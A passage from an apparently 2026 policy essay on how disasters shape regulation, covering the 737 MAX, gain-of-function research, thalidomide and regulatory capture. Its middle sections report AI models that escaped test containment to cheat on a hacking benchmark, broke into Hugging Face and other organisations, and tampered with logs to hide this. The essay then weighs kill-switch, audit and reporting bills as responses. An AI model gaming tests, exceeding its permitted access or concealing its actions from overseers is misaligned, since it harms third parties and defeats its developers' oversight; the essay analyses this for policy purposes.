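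Congress did so in December 2020, 26 months after the first crash. Elias writes that the new law made it illegal to put undue pressure on employees who certify aircraft for the FAA. The law also required a review of assumptions about how pilots react, and repealed two of the 2018 provisions that had promoted faster certification. American Machinist's *FAA Gains New Authority Over Aircraft Manufacturers* (2020) reports that the FAA would also get more technical staff and stop tying employees' pay to goals that manufacturers had influenced. Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* reports that the agency can no longer delegate approval of key safety features.

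Ignorance of the cause does little to explain the delay. The FAA knew within days that a bad sensor reading and MCAS had played a part, and it soon had an estimate of future deaths, but it relied on pilots to handle the problem until the software was ready. Grounding the aircraft in December would have been expensive, but it would probably have added little risk elsewhere, because airlines could have flown older 737s instead.

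People study the 737 MAX because a second crash followed the first. When regulators treat an accident as a one-off and turn out to be right, no committee spends 18 months investigating their decision. The case therefore does not show that regulators should ground every new aircraft after one crash.

### COVID-19 and research on dangerous viruses

Some scientists think the virus that causes COVID-19 passed naturally from animals to people, while others suspect a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on this, but they argue that even a remote chance of a laboratory accident should have been enough for a ban on the riskiest research, known as gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more contagious in order to study them.

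Their argument is about expected harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If there is a 10 percent chance that the research caused the pandemic, its expected toll is 1.5 million deaths. Few scientists do this work, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider its benefits negligible, so a ban seemed to have little downside. Yet in August 2025 they found the research continuing "largely unfettered" around the world. They also thought the issue had become so political that a ban might be harder to achieve than before the pandemic.

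The American record is more mixed than this suggests. The government paused funding for some of this research in 2014, before the pandemic, and lifted the pause in 2017 when it introduced a review process. It announced broader oversight rules in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and a pause in the United States until a new policy was ready. The 2024 and 2025 measures came years after the pandemic began, and no worldwide ban followed.

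Supporters of the research also say that it can show which natural viruses are most likely to start a pandemic, and that a loosely worded ban could stop ordinary vaccine work. Someone who believes this can accept the 10 percent figure and still prefer strict supervision to a ban.

COVID-19 is therefore good evidence that a huge disaster does not guarantee action on a possible cause. Governments did respond to the pandemic, spending enormous sums on vaccines and economic relief, but they did much less to prevent another one. In the United States, for example, about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was dropped from President Biden's main spending bill.

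### Would an AI warning shot help?

Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 in a larger argument against waiting for an AI accident to alarm people into acting. They expect any warning to be ambiguous. AI models have already cheated on tasks and tried to escape their operators' control, but mostly in artificial tests and only some of the time, so people could dismiss each case. When a later model does the same thing a little more competently, people no longer treat it as news.

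They also expect a clear disaster to draw attention to the wrong danger. Their main fear is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They think a superintelligent system that turned against humanity would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to stop it, so they expect a survivable disaster to come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

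One reply is that COVID-19 is a single case, and governments have responded strongly to other threats. They repaired computers before the year 2000, helped secure nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, and began tracking dangerous asteroids. People who make this reply think a response is more likely when the cause is clear, the harm is sudden, and officials have a workable option ready. Sceptics answer that AI is much harder to restrict than risky virus research, because few people profited from that research and many powerful companies profit from AI.

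The disagreement is narrow because Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one. They compare this to how American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks to do it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. The example supports preparation, but it also shows that governments can adopt a prepared policy that doesn't address the cause of the disaster.

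Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that the world had met the warning signs with "a collective shrug". The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has since shown that a government can react to an AI warning within a day. But officials feared hackers and foreign spies rather than a system escaping human control, which fits the prediction that people will draw other lessons. The bills that followed the Hugging Face breach stalled, even though OpenAI's models had left their test environment in that case.

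### Warning shots and international agreements

Agreements between countries are harder to reach than national rules, because a single government cannot impose them. Earlier disasters had very different results:

| Event | Was the cause clear? | Serious harm across borders? | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | No treaty, only voluntary safety reviews |
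| Ozone hole, discovered 1985 | Strongly suspected | Yes | Binding limits on the responsible chemicals in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Limited | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Disputed | Yes | A binding agreement in 2025, without the United States |

Whether the harm crossed borders mattered a great deal. The Three Mile Island accident exposed weaknesses in American rules that the United States could fix on its own. Chernobyl spread radiation across Europe, and Swedish workers detected it before the Soviet Union admitted the accident.

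It also helped that the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. It had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so the agency could draft treaties quickly. No AI institution has comparable standing. However, the Chernobyl conventions imposed only light obligations. They required countries to give warning of accidents and arranged help in emergencies, but they did not require any country to close a reactor.

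The ozone agreement is a better precedent for costly restrictions, and it took much longer. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and for a decade the chemical industry resisted regulation. By the time the hole appeared, a United Nations body had laid the groundwork for a treaty, and the manufacturer DuPont had alternatives it could sell at a profit. Governments signed while scientists were still establishing what had caused the hole, which weakens the claim that countries need certainty about the cause before they agree to act.

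The WHO existed before COVID-19 too, but the pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate. It has no direct means of enforcement, and it left the rules on sharing virus samples for later. We can't tell from five famous cases which condition is essential, because several conditions usually occur together and it is easy to pick out the important ones afterwards. But the cases give little reason to expect a quick and demanding treaty after an AI incident with a disputed cause and no agreed remedy.

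### The Minab school strike

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. It may be the deadliest AI incident of 2026, but its cause is in dispute. After the war began, the American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

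These accounts can all be partly true. Software can work as designed and still direct attention to a school if its information is out of date. A person can make the final decision while relying too heavily on what the system shows. The pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, does not by itself prove that anyone was careless. It leaves little time for checking if the same few people approve every target, but many people can review targets at once, and planners may have studied some for months.

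The remedy is better records of schools and hospitals if outdated intelligence caused the strike, and slower, more independent checks if over-reliance on AI did. The Pentagon holds most of the evidence and had not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began. Until it releases them, nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether the strike was an AI incident or an ordinary intelligence failure in which AI played little part.

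By contrast, in the order against Anthropic, officials acted within a day on a jailbreak that had not led to any known attack. That order let them restrict a company they distrusted, whereas any new restriction after the Minab strike would have fallen on the military itself during a war.

### President Trump's changing position

A leader can acknowledge a risk without accepting strict rules, as President Trump did in autumn 2026. On September 14, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported.

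By early November Trump was telling reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

His tone changed more than his policy. He conceded that there were risks to manage but still rejected strong rules, and his fear of losing a race to China limited which guardrails he would accept. It is unclear why he softened. Coxon's warning, the summer's breaches, private briefings and the midterm elections could all have contributed.

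The task force could be a symbolic response in Maor's sense, an announcement that reassures people but changes little. But if it gets staff, a budget and legal powers, it may still be working on AI risk after the public has lost interest.

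## How remedies are chosen after an incident

When an incident leads to a law, someone has often drafted it beforehand. Public attention usually fades before anyone can write a new law that enough legislators will accept. Governments therefore tend to choose from proposals already in circulation, whatever the cause turns out to be.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice a problem because of an accident or a bad statistic, while specialists spend years refining proposals that may have nothing to do with it. The political mood changes with elections and campaigns. A law becomes likely when somebody brings all three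 together, and Kingdon called the short period when this is possible a policy window.

Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who care about a proposal and look for a problem that will help it pass. Supporters of public transport in American cities, for example, first promoted it as a cure for traffic jams, then as a way to clean the air when pollution became a political issue, and then as a way to save petrol during the fuel shortages of the 1970s. Buses and trains can help with all three problems, so the supporters were not being dishonest, but they had settled on public transport before the shortages and had not asked what would save the most fuel.

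In the bank example, suppose some legislators had spent two years on a bill to license AI companies. When the agent freezes 40,000 accounts, their bill is ready, but the password audit still has to be designed because nobody thought of it before the accident. The legislators can truthfully say the accident shows that AI agents can do damage, and few people will ask whether licensing would have led anyone to find the password.

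### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The US drug law of 1962 began as an attempt to lower prices. In December 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry, and his antitrust subcommittee heard that one company sold a steroid to pharmacists for about eleven times what it cost to make. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required companies to license their patents to competitors after three years and to prove that new drugs worked. The industry fought the bill, and by June 1962 a Senate committee had removed the main patent provisions.

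On July 15, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. Pregnant women in other countries had taken it for morning sickness, and about 10,000 babies were born with missing or malformed limbs or other severe defects. Congress unanimously passed a revised version of Kefauver's bill, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10, twelve weeks after the article.

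The 1962 law's main new requirement was that companies prove their drugs were effective. This would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative but was unsafe. A 1938 law already required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and Kelsey had used it to hold up thalidomide's application. Congress did not restore the patent provisions, which were closest to Kefauver's original concern.

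Parts of the new law did address problems the disaster had exposed. Thalidomide's American distributor had given it to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients, many of whom did not know it was experimental. The law tightened control of such trials and generally required patients' consent. It also ended a rule that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed time, so a less persistent official could no longer let a drug onto the market by missing the deadline.

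### Was the drug law worth its cost?

The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the law had left consumers worse off. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before it and about 16 a year afterwards. He used the earlier relationship between the drug market and new products to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed essentially the whole shortfall to the law.

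The missing drugs would be no loss if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors stop prescribing a drug once they learn that it doesn't work, so sales of drugs introduced before 1962 should have fallen faster than sales of later ones. He found little sign of this. After counting the savings from avoiding ineffective drugs, he put the net cost to consumers at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

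Defenders of the law have two good replies. The number of new drugs had been falling since 1959, so some of the decline probably had other causes. Doctors are also worse at spotting useless drugs than Peltzman's method requires, because many patients recover whatever they take. The law required a review of drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31 percent) ineffective, and doctors had been prescribing many of them for years.

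The legal scholar Ariel Katz added in 2007 that buyers who cannot tell good drugs from bad ones will not pay much extra for good ones, so requiring proof can reward real innovation. On the law's fiftieth anniversary in 2012, the historians Jeremy Greene and Scott Podolsky credited it with making controlled trials a standard part of drug development. None of this shows that Peltzman was wrong about delay, and patients who needed a drug that arrived years late were harmed. But requiring proof of efficacy was a valuable reform, even though it fit the event that prompted it badly.

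### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it never intended to release, could hack (OpenAI, 2026). The models had to solve problems from a test called ExploitGym, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI made them less likely to refuse dangerous tasks and left off the filters that protect its public products.

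The models tried to cheat by escaping the test environment. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers, broke into its systems and took the answers. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write that the escape began around July 9 and the attack lasted from July 11 to 13. They describe the incident as the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation from start to finish without human direction.

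Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent it was, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

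OpenAI did not find evidence of the escape until July 18 or 19, according to Covino and colleagues. It announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. A week later it added that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the same incident.

The full scale emerged at a Senate hearing on September 30, when Chris Painter, who runs METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to help assess the models' behaviour, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. They spent days hiding their cheating, partly by trying to interfere with the logs. Painter called the attack an offshoot of this larger effort to cheat.

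### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic began the review on July 23, notified the organisations on July 27 and went public on July 30. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

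Anthropic had told these models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, so they had not broken out of their environment. They mostly took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Another suspected that it was on the real internet, but then concluded that it was not. The newest stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic treats this as a hopeful sign but warns that three separate accidents are not a controlled comparison.

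Meta followed on August 5. Its model had hacked another company during a test that also involved Irregular and unintended internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Citing people familiar with the matter, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model also changed the company's internal systems.

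LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists more cases that came out later: a fourth at Anthropic, three companies that Google's Gemini hacked during testing in May, and an OpenAI break-in to a non-public Australian government health portal. Several of these had happened before the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic found its first three only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check. Requiring one company to disclose an incident can therefore uncover others that nobody knew about.

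### Three readings of the breach

People who agreed on these facts drew different lessons from them. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, distinguishes three readings:

- Enthusiasts were impressed that the models were so capable. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called it "quite mind-blowing" that they had done everything autonomously, though his own company was the victim.
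- People who fear an AI catastrophe were alarmed for the same reason. The campaign group ControlAI renewed its call for an international ban on superintelligent AI.
- Many security specialists blamed OpenAI. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

Klonick, a law professor, argues that OpenAI's account also served as an advertisement, because it presented a failure of control as proof of how powerful its models were. She does not accuse the company of staging the breach. She worries that legislators who accept this account will write rules for unstoppable machines instead of careless companies.

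I find her description more convincing for Anthropic and Meta than for OpenAI. She writes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", but OpenAI had reported the day before that its models used a previously unknown flaw, which took real ability to find. OpenAI was still responsible for testing dangerous models with safeguards off and failing to notice for more than a week that they had got out. Capable models and weak supervision both contributed, so a good remedy has to account for both.

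### Bills that came before the breach

The two main bills in the House of Representatives were largely ready before OpenAI's announcement. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The sponsors then cited the breach as a reason to pass the bill.

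The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would have 15 days to report a covered incident. After such an incident, the Homeland Security secretary could order them to slow or shut down a system. Ignoring such an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

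Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the independent-audit bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the same day. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as part of a larger draft they had already released. IAPP's *A view from DC* shows that the June draft already included independent audits, building on an idea from an Illinois bill.

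The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The very largest would also need a licensed organisation to assess their safety measures at least every six months, including for models they use only internally. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give written reasons and state what would get the order lifted. The current secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not clearly do either in his June order against Anthropic.

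Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had also proposed a remedy before OpenAI's announcement, suggesting that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before release. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes him as saying afterwards, "This is precisely why we need secure testing with government agencies engaged". Testing before release would not have prevented a breach that happened during testing, though government testers might have asked how OpenAI ran its own tests.

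All this fits Kingdon's account well, but we can't judge how well a proposal addresses the failure by its age. The audit bill predates the breach, but it covers internal testing and so addresses the failure better than the agent-security bill, which came afterwards.

### Responses designed after the breach

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the agent-security bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on September 3. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organisations that deploy agents (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). These would cover lists of the agents in use, checks on their reliability and tamper-proof logs of what they do. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal contractors would face pressure to meet them.

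Tamper-proof logs would have been useful at OpenAI, where agents tried to interfere with the records. A list of Hugging Face's own agents would not have revealed agents belonging to someone else. The bill is mainly about companies that use agents, but the breach began at a company developing them.

On July 31, the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI. The letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) raised OpenAI's failure to detect the attack in real time and safeguards that can keep defenders from using AI. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure rules. These proposals closely match the July and August incidents.

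Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI on September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company that day to give federal cybersecurity agencies information for assessing its models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley chaired the September hearing, where he argued for a simple liability rule, "if you break it, you pay for it." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend.

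A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California on September 29 under the state's computer-access law. Liu reports that LASST wants no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

If the court agreed, a further break-in could put OpenAI in contempt of court. But computer-crime laws often depend on intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent acts against its developer's wishes. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that Congress should consider strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would then have to pay even if nobody could prove that it had meant harm or been careless.

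The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission had begun its inquiry that summer and reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Consumer protection law addresses the hacking of a company only indirectly, but the commission can use it against a developer that promises careful testing and does something else, without waiting for Congress.

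The companies changed their own practices faster than any of these bodies could act. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and tightened its infrastructure controls, which slowed its research. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI also planned more isolated test environments and stricter requirements for how models behave throughout development. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and later built a tool that monitors models as they work and blocks apparent escape attempts. Meta said it was investigating. These changes address the cause most directly, but each company can quietly reverse them when they become inconvenient.

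| Response | What it would do | Part of the failure it addresses | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a working off switch and let the government order its use | A system that is still out of control | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Require outside audits and 72-hour incident reports | Poor testing practices and missing disclosure | Not passed, referred to two House committees |
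| Stop Rogue AI Act | Set mostly voluntary standards for tracking agents | Unreliable records of what agents did | Not passed |
| Senate inquiries | Obtain documents and testimony | Missing facts | Hearing held, Senate changes hands in January |
| LASST lawsuit | Bar OpenAI from unauthorised access | Harm to outsiders | OpenAI is contesting it |
| FTC probe | Examine possible unfair or deceptive practices | Safety promises that companies may not have kept | Under way |
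| Companies' own changes | Isolate tests better and monitor models | Escape and late detection | Partly in place, voluntary |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since it was referred to committees on the day it was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported on November 26 that Lieu still wanted his bill passed between the election and the new Congress. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Lieu's new position as chair of the House Democrats' caucus should make it easier for him to try again.

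### Does a shutdown power address the cause?

Klonick argues that a kill switch solves the problem as OpenAI described it, a machine too powerful to contain. It would not fix the problems she sees in the breach, such as disabled safeguards, poor containment and the lack of outside oversight or clear liability. She would prefer that Congress require incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, and security standards for internal tests, and establish liability for harm to third parties. She also warns that a poor rule can be very hard to replace, citing cookie notices, which still appear across websites although they do little for privacy.

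The dates support her. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, and OpenAI found evidence of the escape on July 18 or 19, so nobody could have ordered a shutdown until at least five days after the attack was over. OpenAI already had an off switch and deactivated the prototype once it knew what had happened, but it had no way of noticing in time. In the bank example, e is the share of the harm that a measure prevents. For an off switch here, e would have been close to zero.

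The breach may not have triggered the government's power. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that a covered incident generally has to occur outside structured testing, and this one began in a test. The sponsors could reply that the models were no longer in a test when they entered Hugging Face's servers. It helps their argument that the bill defines one kind of testing as taking place in a "controlled environment", but the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. A court might have to decide whether the exemption applies, perhaps while a model was still running.

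The bill would also be hard to apply to the June jailbreak, which had led to no known attack. The bill's triggers are sabotage of a shutdown, concealment by the model, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. None of these clearly covers a flaw in a model's safeguards. Yet the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to both incidents.

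The sponsors have a better case beyond those two incidents. No federal law requires a developer to be able to stop its own systems, and a future attack might still be under way when somebody notices it. The agents in July were already trying to hide what they had done. Lieu told CNBC in August that continuing hacks made the bill more urgent (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). An off switch is also a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so someone who sets H, the size of the harm, very high can support one even if it would have done nothing in July.

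They also argue that an explicit power is better than an improvised one. Lieu's office called the government's use of export law in June awkward. Under his bill, the Homeland Security secretary would have to report every order to Congress. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court. An answer to the request would be due within five days, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and would not stop a government from using export controls again.

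Klonick and the sponsors disagree less than they appear to. The bill includes incident reports, which she wants, and nothing prevents Congress from passing it together with the audit bill. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, asks for both kinds of measure in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), which calls the breach a foreseeable failure of governance and recommends independent evaluations, compulsory reports and a government power to intervene. The danger is that legislators will pass the kill switch, feel that they have dealt with the breach, and miss the chance to pass anything else.

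### How well would audits have worked?

Auditors would probably have had more success at Anthropic and Meta than at OpenAI. An auditor checking whether the test environments at Anthropic and Meta were offline could have found that they were not. Nobody knew about the flaw at OpenAI, so no auditor could have listed it, but one could have asked how quickly the company would notice an escape.

Audits would also take time to start. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in December 2026, the commerce department would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a licensed auditor. If the department took all 180 days, that deadline would fall in summer 2028 at the earliest. The separate annual audits would begin around December 2027. AI companies will release many models before these audits start, so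 their voluntary changes matter a great deal.

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials can raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill will not cover those models.

### The gap in rules on internal testing

Most AI rules begin to apply when a company releases a model. The Hugging Face breach happened during a private test of two models, one of them an unreleased prototype. Covino and colleagues write that no federal rule requires American companies to report on internal models or incidents involving them. California, Illinois and New York have laws on frontier models, but the breach probably fell below their reporting thresholds. Under California's law, for instance, a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

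The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill on the forum LessWrong, reads its "loss of control" trigger as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. That reading seems right, although the bill does not define the phrase. Whether Anthropic lost control of its models is less clear, because they were doing what it had asked, though on the wrong computers.

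The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has a similar gap. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but by that the Act means planned trials of a system's intended purpose, a description that hardly fits an escape. The exemption probably covers OpenAI's prototype. Whether it covers GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear, because some customers already had that model.

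The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models on the EU market to report serious incidents, but it defines these by consequences such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The theft of a few datasets may not qualify. A voluntary code of practice also asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Even where the Act applied, the European Commission could not fine developers of such models until August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack.

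There are reasons to treat internal testing more lightly. Developers test models to find out whether they are dangerous, and they may test less if every surprise leads to an investigation. A duty to report all strange behaviour would also give regulators more reports than they could handle. LawAI cites an Axios report that companies and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something questionable.

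A narrower rule could avoid most of this. It could require developers to report any case in which a model enters an outsider's system without permission, even if it happened in a test or no one was hurt. That would have covered OpenAI's breach, Anthropic's three cases and Meta's, while letting companies handle the great majority of odd test results themselves.

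## How established firms can gain from rules made after accidents

Audits, licences and compulsory reports cost money, and a large company can usually afford them more easily than its smaller competitors. It may also have helped write the rules. Economists have argued for more than fifty years about how often regulation benefits the companies it restrains.

### Why an industry might want regulation

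In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer protection from competitors over cash, because cash would attract new companies to share it. American limits on oil imports, for example, cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. A direct payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

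Regulation can also hold back a rival industry. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station. Trucks that served two or more stations, and so competed with the railways, could carry only 7,000.

Such rules survive because few people have a reason to fight them. The oil limits cost about 200 million Americans $25 each a year, too little to justify a trip to Washington, while a refiner stood to gain or lose millions. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that compact groups organise more successfully than scattered ones.

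Stigler's own figures show that regulation doesn't always favor the largest companies. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler thought this was because small companies have more influence in politics than in the market.

Sam Peltzman, the economist who criticised the 1962 drug law, revised the theory in 1976. He assumed that regulators want support from both companies and consumers. Suppose a regulator has set the price that gives an industry its highest profit. A slightly lower price would cost the industry almost nothing, since profit barely changes near its peak, but it would please consumers. The regulator therefore gains support by setting the price below the one the industry wants. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) adds that even rules that improve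 health or safety can favour large companies. Its examples are drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to close or sell up.

Companies seldom campaign for such rules alone. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because legal shops were closed one day a week. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could repeat the Baptists' arguments in public with quiet support from the bootleggers. Fossil-fuel companies were in the bootleggers' position after Chernobyl, when many sincere opponents of nuclear power were already arguing against it in public.

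Companies can also influence a regulator without offering it anything. In the bank example, the agent's maker may be the only organisation that understands how it works. Officials ask the company to explain the failure, learn its vocabulary, and perhaps hire some of its engineers. After a few years they may sincerely see the problem as the company does. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, note that capture often works through such differences in expertise, the movement of people between industry and government, and influence over what officials discuss.

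### What would prove capture

It is easy to suspect capture and hard to prove it, because almost any rule leaves some company better off. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should therefore:

1. Say what the public interest is, in a way that others can challenge.
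2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause this shift and did enough to plausibly explain a good part of it.

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the first federal railway regulator. Olney predicted that the regulator would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while increasingly taking the railways' view. Scholars have long quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it is evidence only of what one interested person expected to happen.

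New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding, mainly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss concede that the proof is incomplete even in their closest case, the board that controlled American airline routes until the 1980s. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that researchers could infer the public interest from the laws Congress has passed. This works when a company distorts how an agency applies a law, but works badly when the company helped write it.

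Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where a rule still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. The bank audit had a net gain of $70 million. Suppose a software company persuades the regulator to make every bank use its product, which adds $50 million to the cost. The audit still has a net gain of $20 million, so the capture is weak. The sensible response is to remove the software requirement and keep the audit. If the product adds $100 million instead, the audit has a net loss of $30 million and the capture is strong.

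### How the same bill favours a large company

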